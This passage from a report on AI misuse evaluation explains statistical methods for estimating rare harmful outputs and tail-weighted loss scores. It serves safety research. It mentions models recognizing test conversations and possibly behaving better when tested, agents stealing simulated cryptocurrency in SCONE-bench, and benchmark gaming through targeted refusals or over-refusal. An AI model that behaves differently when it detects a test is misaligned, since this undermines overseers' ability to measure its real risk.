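| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of tries can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B with few tries, but to more questions after 1,000 tries per question. Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B looked almost equally safe after one try but very different after 10,000.

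The two columns measure slightly different things. For the single try, the researchers had the model choose its most likely next word at every step, but for the 10,000 answers they sampled randomly. The 74% in the last column is the share of questions that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not the share of answers that were harmful.

Another model graded the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of questions at least once through those mistakes alone. Such mistakes probably aren't the main explanation, because the grader flagged only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B, which implies an error rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 on that model's answers. It could still make more mistakes on models that phrase their refusals differently.

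### Importance sampling

Generating 10,000 answers to every question is expensive and still isn't enough to measure rarer failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

Importance sampling reduces the work by drawing answers from a substitute model that gives harmful ones more often. The evaluator then counts each harmful answer for less, to make up for how much more often the substitute produces it. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the substitute, the estimate is

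$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the substitute gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the substitute does so half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the substitute, the evaluator counts each one from the substitute as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer. In 500 tries the substitute gives about 250 harmful answers, which add up to 250/5,000 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. With 500 tries on the original model, the evaluator would have about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

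The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. The substitute gives answer x with probability q(x), so on average that answer contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × h(x), which simplifies to p(x)h(x). The sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers is the original model's chance of giving a harmful one. This works only if the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

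*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. The comparison is convincing for failures that happen at least once in a thousand tries or so. It is weak for rarer failures because the ordinary estimates used 10,000 answers, which would include only about one harmful answer at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The paper also gives some estimates far too low for the researchers to check, including one of 5 in a trillion.

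That last figure is Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another model reworded the question in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training, the highest estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the change, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. So a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how a model will respond when people ask in their own words.

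### When the correction fails

An estimator can be correct on average even if almost every test gives a wrong estimate, which is a problem because an evaluator usually runs only one test. Suppose the original model has two equally likely ways to give a harmful answer, and the substitute almost never uses the second. Most tests will include only the first, so their estimates will be half the true rate. Occasionally a test will include the second, which gets a very large weight and makes the estimate far too high. These rare overestimates bring the average over all tests up to the true rate.

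Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to reduce this problem. They also point out that the earlier method builds its substitute from examples of the harmful output, and these are hard to get if the output is very rare. They tested their own method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had reliable independent estimates. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The errors were still large. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, 95% of estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. The other model has 2.6 billion parameters, and they chose artificial events because the true probabilities could be checked.

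A method can also return an estimate of exactly zero because it never found the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observed this in very small models with failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad, but another method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were treated as much worse. For catastrophic misuse, underestimates do seem much worse, since a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a false zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

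Importance sampling can also concentrate on the prompts most likely to cause failures. Kim and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems with varied names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of the failures by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction 2/7 appeared in the question. Sampling such cases more often, and correcting for the oversampling, reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. But they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to study, so their results don't show that the method can find a failure nobody has seen.

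### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took a different approach. They wanted to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands of queries would be after testing only a few hundred. Their method has these steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries and measure p, the probability that the model gives the harmful output, for each one. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small p.
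2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ψ = A + B ln n, where n means that one query in n scores at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of a few standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. Under it, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

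Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance. One query in 100 is at least as bad as the tenth-worst, and one in 1,000 is as bad as the worst. Between these two levels, −ln p, where p is the chance of the harmful output, falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the forecast chance is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. At that scale, a model that looked safe in the test would have at least one query that produces the harmful output fairly often.

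Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and earlier versions of both from before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports the 86% figure.

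If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by at most one order of magnitude and the average error was 1.7 orders, the rest must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Such errors matter less when both the forecast and the true probability are tiny, and the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one, so it makes the more dangerous kind of error less often.

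In most of these experiments, the harmful output was one fixed sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling any answers. A model could give the same information in many other words, so that probability understates the risk. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term. The average error in that test was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

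Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment would be harmful, which is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where pᵢ is the probability for query i. If 100,000 people each send a query that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

In all these tests, the later queries came from the same source as the test queries, and there were at most a few thousand times as many of them. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who learn from each refusal and change their approach. A new kind of jailbreak falls outside the pool of queries used to fit the line, so the line can't predict how often it will succeed.

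### Reaching a rare outcome in stages

The methods based on a substitute model need access to a model's inner workings, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and answers. It estimates an exceedance probability, the chance that a score passes a stated threshold, by splitting one rare event into several fairly common ones.

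They used it, for instance, to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. From those they generated similar prompts that also passed 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth, which passed 1,719. A third round raised the level to 8,118. Among the 1,000 prompts in the last set, about 335 reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

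$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 \approx 0.00034$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have been expected to produce only one answer of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, along with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They measured only very long answers and, in the open models, repetitive ones, which waste computing power but are not misuse. They checked their estimates against ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed with the sampling results. They did not make this comparison for the two commercial models or for much rarer events.

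To apply the method to misuse, an evaluator would need a graded measure of harm instead of length. That could be difficult, because the method has to find answers that are slightly more harmful than the rest before it can find very harmful ones. If nearly every answer is a refusal with a score of zero, there is no top tenth to keep. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias the estimate, and the StrongREJECT grader used in the repeated-sampling experiment has only five possible scores.

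The results also depend heavily on the prompts. RareTrap builds them randomly from the vocabulary of another language model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect with real users.

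### Real users and real attackers

Realistic prompts can come from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used a grader to count bad replies in 20 categories, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user. After the new model's release, they compared these forecasts with the model's actual behavior.

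The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, at 1.7 per 100,000 conversations when the real rate was 35. It was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did better in most categories whose rates changed a lot.

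Models are also less likely to recognize realistic conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a traditional benchmark will underestimate how often it fails in real use, and a larger benchmark will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

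Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula for a clean run, the chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as in importance sampling.

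Their data may also miss many attackers. The main experiments used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic reported both used a coding agent. An attacker may also ask a more capable new model for things nobody bothered to ask the old one for.

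Benchmarks of harmful requests have the opposite weakness. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Kaur points out that a test designed to trigger failures doesn't necessarily show how often they occur in use. Kaur compared two such benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack prompts that could be used to check this.

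### Graders and rare events

The rarer the failure, the more accurate the grader has to be. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A million answers would produce about 100 false alarms and one real failure, so the estimated rate would be about 100 times too high. People can check the flagged answers and remove the false alarms. Harmful answers that the grader misses are a worse problem, because nobody will read a million unflagged answers to find them. Importance sampling doesn't correct the grader's errors, since it only estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers.

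### How often and how much

All these methods estimate how often a harmful output occurs, not how much harm it causes. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many times attackers try. If a request works once in 10,000 tries, someone who asks once will almost certainly fail, but someone with a program that repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of success, unless the developer notices and blocks them. Attackers can easily discard refusals but may not be able to tell correct instructions from wrong ones, so a rare harmful answer is more useful for writing a scam letter than for difficult laboratory work.

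Severity can still help an evaluator decide how much testing is enough. Kaur proposes a rule based on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay an acceptable one. If it is 100 times as bad, and the evaluator initially considers the model equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable, a clean result has to shift those odds by a factor of 100. When a dangerous model fails once in 100 tries and an acceptable one half as often, this takes 915 clean prompts. When the dangerous model fails once in 10,000 tries, it takes about 92,000. If releasing that model were 1,000 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the number of prompts would rise by only half, to about 138,000. The number of prompts therefore depends much more on how rare the failure is than on how much damage it would do.

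## What would a tail-weighted score look like?

A tail-weighted score gives severe outcomes more influence than a success rate does. Banks and insurers already use such scores, and evaluators could use them for AI misuse. But different scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, and the scores most sensitive to severe losses can depend almost entirely on one test item. Evaluators should therefore report several numbers and compare each with what attackers achieve without the model.

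### Two models and 100 scenarios

In an invented example, an evaluator writes 100 scenarios, each with an attacker, a victim and a possible loss, and treats them as equally likely. With help from model A, 20 attacks succeed, each causing a $10,000 loss. With help from model B, only two succeed, but they cause losses of $10,000 and $5 million.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
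| Success rate | 20% | 2% | A |
| Severity-weighted mean | $2,000 | $50,100 | B |
| 95% value at risk | $10,000 | $0 | A |
| 95% expected shortfall | $10,000 | $1,002,000 | B |
| Chance of a loss above $1,000 | 20% | 2% | A |
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 0% | 1% | B |
| Average best result of ten attempts | $8,900 | $479,000 | B |

### How each score works

The severity-weighted mean is the average loss per attack:

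$$\bar{L} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i \, S_i$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of scenario i, pᵢ is its chance of success, and Sᵢ is its severity, as in the harm equation. In the example, every weight is 1/100. The mean is the simplest way to include severity, but it doesn't show how the losses are spread across scenarios. A model that caused a loss of $50,100 in every scenario would have the same mean as model B.

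Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the losses. At level p, it is the smallest amount that the loss stays at or below with probability at least p:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge p\}$$

Model B causes no loss in 98 of the 100 scenarios, so its 95% VaR is $0. It would still be $0 if the largest loss were $5 billion instead of $5 million. Rockafellar and Uryasev make this objection in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), and add that VaR can jump after a small increase in the level. Both models have a VaR of $10,000 at 99%, but model B's is $5 million at 99.5%. According to *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* (2026), banks and insurers often use one of these two levels.

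VaR can also hide a risk when an evaluator divides a test into parts. Suppose fraud and hacking each have an independent 4% chance of causing a $1 million loss. Each has a 95% VaR of $0, but the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so their combined VaR is $1 million. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a good risk measure should have. One is that the combined risk should never exceed the sum of the separate risks, which VaR violates here. *Subadditivity re–examined* argues that VaR rarely has this problem in practice. That finding is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because the problem does occur at high quantiles when independent losses have a tail index below 1.

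Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst share of cases:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

For model B, the worst 5% of scenarios are the two successes and three failures, so the 95% expected shortfall is $5,010,000 / 5 = $1,002,000. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that similar-sounding definitions give different answers for a list of scenarios. For model B, the average of all losses strictly above the VaR would be $2,505,000, and the average of all losses at or above it would be $50,100. Evaluators should therefore publish the formula they use. Expected shortfall satisfies all four of Artzner's properties, but it depends only on the worst 5% of scenarios, so model A's would be $10,000 whether five attacks succeeded or 100.

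An exceedance probability fixes the size of the loss and reports how often losses pass it:

$$\mathrm{EP}(t) = P(L > t)$$

A score that counts how often losses exceed a threshold is the same whether a loss is just above it or a thousand times larger, so evaluators need more than one threshold. But this kind of score works even if evaluators can only rank outcomes by severity and can't put a price on them. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, for example, grades an agent's actions from 0 to 6. Without a defense, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached at least grade 3 in 70% of runs, at least grade 4 in 62% and grade 6 in 2%, while three other models never rose above grade 0. Averaging the grades would require an assumption about how much worse a 6 is than a 4.

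The best result among k attempts is the largest of k losses. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the best one passes a threshold t is

$$P(\max(L_1,\dots,L_k) > t) = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{EP}(t))^k$$

Scoring the best of k attempts suits an attacker who can keep trying and recognize success. It suits k separate attackers less well, because their victims bear all the losses, not just the largest. The score also depends heavily on k. For model B, the median best result is $0 with ten attempts and $5 million with 69 or more.

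These scores disagree because model A causes more losses above $1,000 and model B causes more above $1 million. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a stricter comparison, in which one risk is larger only if it is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given loss threshold. If one model is worse by that test, all the severity-based scores above rank it as worse, apart from ties. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide how much a severe loss matters compared with many small ones, and choosing a formula makes that decision implicitly.

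### Tail scores in practice

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used expected shortfall to compare eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. It measured bias, unfairness, unethical answers and unreliable facts rather than misuse. Three AI judges graded each answer, and *SHARP* combined the grades into a risk score on a logarithmic scale.

They report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results for whole models don't include such a pair. The mean and the 95% expected shortfall rank the eleven models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and the tail scores of those two differ by only 8%. In this test, an evaluator who used the simple average would have reached almost the same conclusions.

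One probable reason is that the grades have a ceiling, so no single answer can outweigh all the others the way one huge theft can. The worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them, contributed 53% of total risk for the safest model and 19% for the riskiest. A tail score is more likely to change a ranking when severity has no ceiling and models fail in different ways.

A score in dollars can vary over a much wider range. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An AI agent attacks copies of the contracts in a simulation, and its score is the amount it steals. On one contract, called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, but both results would count the same in a success rate.

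SCONE-bench also shows that a few items can determine a dollar score. The researchers looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, to exclude attacks the models might have seen in training. The agents broke 19 of these contracts, worth up to $4.6 million, and two of them accounted for 92% of that value. Opus 4.5 stole $3.7 million from 13 contracts, and about 95% of it apparently came from one contract, FPC. Without FPC, its score would be roughly $200,000.

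The amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of its code. A model's total therefore depends on which contracts the benchmark includes as well as on the model's skill. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the total but prefer it to the success rate because attackers care about money. That justifies reporting dollars, but not reporting the total alone.

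### When one scenario decides the result

To see how stable a score is, an evaluator can draw 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculate the score again. The chance that such a resample omits model B's $5 million case is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 37\%$$

In those resamples, model B's expected shortfall is at most $10,000, so it looks no worse than model A. In another 26% of resamples, the case appears at least twice and the expected shortfall is about $2 million or more. A 95% interval runs from $0 to about $3 million.

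The evaluator needs a larger number of severe scenarios. If ten scenarios in a list of 1,000 led to multimillion-dollar losses, a resample would almost never omit all ten. Adding harmless scenarios doesn't help, because a resample of any long list omits a given item about 37% of the time.

Real losses can be just as lopsided. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) lists 668 losses in the information industry, with a median of $37,740 and a mean of $12 million. A single $5 billion loss makes up about 62% of the total, and without it the mean would be $4.6 million. The researchers question whether such large recorded losses always materialize, so they also tried methods that discard the largest ones, and the estimated tail index changed greatly with the method. In a misuse score, discarding the largest losses would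 remove the cases the score is meant to capture.

Expected shortfall is particularly hard to estimate. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that, for heavy-tailed losses, the error in estimating it is typically much larger than the error in estimating a high quantile. Better use of the testing budget can reduce the error. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for language-model workflows with many steps. It runs a small pilot, estimates which steps most influence the expected shortfall, and uses most of the remaining queries on those. In a test of payment fraud, these might be the steps where the victim's staff check a transfer. But a step whose importance did not show up in the pilot would get few extra queries.

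More runs can't correct a bad estimate of severity. The $5 million in the example might be one expert's guess about what a company would lose. If the true figure were below $190,000, model B would have a lower mean than model A. If it were below $40,000, model B would also have a lower expected shortfall. The weight is also a guess. If the $5 million case should have a weight of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, model B's mean would be about $600 and model A would look worse.

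Market prices can only partly replace such guesses. *BountyBench* (2025) values an AI agent's work by the rewards companies pay for finding and fixing software flaws. It assigns no separate value to exploiting a flaw, and a company may pay the same reward for two flaws that would cost its customers very different amounts.

### Infinite means

If the tail index is 1 or below, the mean loss is infinite, and so is the expected shortfall, because it averages all losses beyond a quantile. Quantiles and exceedance probabilities remain finite. The loss records discussed earlier leave open whether cyber losses fall in this range, so a score that requires a finite mean is risky. Chen and Wang recommend that analysts who can't rule out an infinite mean use methods based on the order of the losses instead of their averages.

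If the mean is infinite, two evaluators who sampled scenarios in the same way could give the same model very different scores just because one ran a longer test. At a tail index of 0.7, a test with ten times as many scenarios would typically have an average about 2.7 times as high.

One solution is to cap the losses, so that anything above an amount c counts as c. The capped mean is the area under the exceedance curve up to the cap:

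$$E[\min(L, c)] = \int_0^c P(L > x)\,dx$$

It is always finite, but the choice of cap can matter a great deal. The table shows the capped mean for losses that follow a Pareto law starting at $10,000:

| Tail index | Cap of $10 million | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | $44,000 | $49,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.9 | $110,000 | $226,000 | $411,000 |
| 0.7 | $241,000 | $1.03 million | $4.17 million |

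The cap makes little difference at a tail index of 1.24, the estimate from French police complaints, but at 0.7, raising the cap a hundredfold multiplies the mean by about four. Chen and Wang warn that capping can give misleading results for this reason.

A cap is easier to defend if it corresponds to a real limit. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) shows how to calculate a finite mean when losses have a known maximum, even if the data seem to imply an infinite one. In a designed test, the maximum is often known because the evaluator decides how much money the victim has. But if the evaluator chooses the cap after seeing the results, that choice can determine which model looks safer.

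Another option is median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the VaR. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) applied it to losses too heavy-tailed for expected shortfall. Median shortfall is finite for any tail, and it is stable because a single extreme loss barely affects it. For the same reason, it is a poor choice for an evaluator looking for such a loss. Model B's worst five scenarios are $5 million, $10,000 and three zeros, so its median shortfall is $0.

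### What the model adds

None of these scores measures a model's contribution unless the evaluator also knows what attackers could do without it. For exceedance probabilities, the contribution is

$$\Delta(t) = P(L_{\text{with AI}} > t) - P(L_{\text{without AI}} > t)$$

Comparing outcomes with and without AI can reverse a ranking. Suppose the attacker in model B's $5 million scenario would have succeeded without AI, while all the other successful attacks would have failed. Model B then adds $100 to the mean loss and model A adds $2,000. Amazon's rule for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons already compares participants with and without AI, but mainly by their average ratings. A study with the same design could compare how many in each group pass a severe threshold, but it would need far more participants.

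SCONE-bench has no such baseline. Real attackers had already exploited every contract in it, so the $4.6 million measures what the agents could do rather than how much harm they would add. In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues had two agents search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and the search with GPT-5 cost $3,476. This is closer to a measure of added harm, but the baseline is still not zero, because a real attacker independently used one of the flaws to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

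The baseline also adds uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate two rare outcomes instead of one. Using the same scenarios with and without AI reduces this uncertainty, since differences between victims cancel out. The comparison should include the other AI tools that attackers can already get, or the score will count help that was available before a new model's release as that model's contribution.

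### Gaming, reproducibility and false precision

Tail scores are easy to game if the scenarios are public. A developer could train model B to refuse the one request behind the $5 million loss. Its expected shortfall would drop from $1,002,000 to $2,000, although the model might still help with every similar theft outside the test. An evaluator can make this harder by keeping the severe scenarios secret, replacing them regularly and testing several versions of each.

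Whoever selects the scenarios can also change the score without changing the model. Adding 100 scenarios in which every attack fails would halve model B's mean, its expected shortfall and its chance of a loss above $1 million. Evaluators should therefore fix the scenarios and their weights before testing any model. Thresholds create a different incentive, since a model could help with many thefts of $900,000 without raising the count of losses above $1 million.

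A developer can lower almost any harm score by making a model refuse more requests, including legitimate ones. Abhishek and colleagues warn that a low score in their test may reflect refusals or evasive answers. Evaluators should publish how often the model refuses legitimate requests alongside the misuse results.

Other researchers can't reproduce a severity score unless they know how the evaluator defined harm, and many papers don't explain even the simpler judgment of whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models. It found that 66 reported an attack success rate, but 23 gave no definition of harm and 18 left the decision to the model that graded the answers. The instructions to those graders ranged from one line asking for a 1-to-5 rating to a detailed set of rules. In SHARP, two of the three AI judges were also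 among the models tested, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got the best score. The ranking may well be right, but it would be more convincing if none of the judges were also being tested.

For misuse tests, several experts could estimate the severity of each scenario before anyone runs a model. The evaluator could then publish the scores calculated from their low and high estimates. If estimates of the largest loss range from $500,000 to $50 million, the expected shortfall ranges from about $100,000 to $10 million, so reporting it as $1,002,000 would be too precise. Abhishek and colleagues suggest sorting models into risk tiers when the models' intervals overlap. Their own test could separate about 80% of model pairs, and a misuse test with only a few severe scenarios would probably separate fewer.

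### A proposed set of numbers

The following set is a proposal, not an established standard. For each model, and for attackers without it, an evaluator would report:

1. The success rate across all scenarios.
2. The chance of a loss above $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion, with 95% intervals.
3. The mean loss up to a cap fixed in advance.
4. The same mean without the scenario that contributes most to it.
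5. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes $100,000.

The set leaves out VaR because exceedance probabilities contain the same information and are easier to compare across tests. It leaves out expected shortfall because the fourth number shows more directly whether a few scenarios dominate. Expected shortfall would still be reasonable for a test with bounded grades and hundreds of items.

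For the two invented models, suppose that one attack in 100 succeeds without AI, at a cost of $10,000. With a cap of $10 million, the results would be:

| | Without AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| Loss above $100,000 | 0% (0 to 3.6%) | 0% (0 to 3.6%) | 1% (0.03 to 5.4%) |
| Loss above $10 million or $1 billion | 0% (0 to 3.6%) | 0% (0 to 3.6%) | 0% (0 to 3.6%) |
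| Capped mean loss | $100 | $2,000 | $50,100 |
| Capped mean without the largest scenario | $0 | $1,900 | $100 |
| At least one loss above $100,000 in ten attempts | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The intervals treat the scenarios as a random sample of possible attacks, an assumption that favors the test. Even so, the results for each model are consistent with a loss above $10 million in 3% of attacks. Model A clearly makes small thefts more common, while Model B may make large ones possible. The evidence for large thefts comes from one scenario, so the evaluator should next write more scenarios like it and test both models again.

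## How could a targeted attack be tested from start to finish?

An evaluator could test most of a targeted attack by building a fictional company, letting people and AI agents attack it, and asking independent experts what the damage would cost. Existing tests cover the technical steps in the middle of such an attack, but they usually choose the victim for the attacker, leave out the victim's staff, and stop before anyone loses money. Risk models fill those gaps with expert estimates, which are hardest to make for the largest losses.

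### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

Murray and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to convert hacking scores into dollars. Each of their nine scenarios combines an attacker, a victim and a method, such as a criminal gang using ransomware against a small business. They rated attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each scenario, they estimated the four factors in their version of the harm equation (attackers, attempts, success and damage), first without AI and then with it.

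To estimate the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics such as getting into a network or moving between machines. In their model every step must succeed, so the overall chance is

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where sᵢ is success at step i and B is the hardest benchmark task that the AI can solve. If an attack has five steps and each works 60% of the time, the whole attack works about 8% of the time. At 70% per step it works about 17% of the time, so a modest improvement at every step more than doubles the result.

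The value of B comes from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest challenges, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. Nobody has data that link these scores to the success of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI that could solve a given task but nothing harder, then estimate each factor. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, although two of the nine scenarios begin with phishing.

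The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. It has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert made 50 sets of estimates. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons online and estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts.

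A simulation combines the experts' estimates. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a figure for annual harm. The figures from many runs form a distribution.

### Where the estimates are weakest

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may mean that quantities are harder to judge, but Murray and colleagues point out that it could simply reflect the fact that quantities have no upper limit. Two experts can differ a thousandfold on a loss but by at most 100 percentage points on a probability.

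Murray and colleagues found that the four main factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in total harm, so it would be too strong to attribute most of it to the quantities. However, eight of the nine scenarios in that analysis relied on the language model's estimates, which varied less than the human ones.

The damage estimate has a particular weakness, because its average depends heavily on the highest plausible value. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution with the mean

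$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Take two experts who agree that a successful attack most likely costs $500,000 and costs at least $100,000. If one sets the maximum at $2 million, the mean is about $680,000. If the other sets it at $20 million, the mean is about $3.7 million. They agree about the typical attack, but their estimates of harm differ more than fivefold because of the number for which they have the least evidence.

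The same effect produced some odd results. In the scenarios for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce total harm. This is partly because the language model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI would lead ransomware gangs to attack larger companies and found no clear ones. This is weak evidence, since the same problem affects the estimates for large companies.

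The final distribution shows uncertainty about the average harm per year, but it is easy to misread as showing how much harm could occur in a bad year. If every expert agreed that a $1 billion attack would happen once a century, each run of the simulation would give $10 million a year, and no run would show a $1 billion loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest modeling the largest losses separately. They also note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount.

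### Attacks on simulated networks

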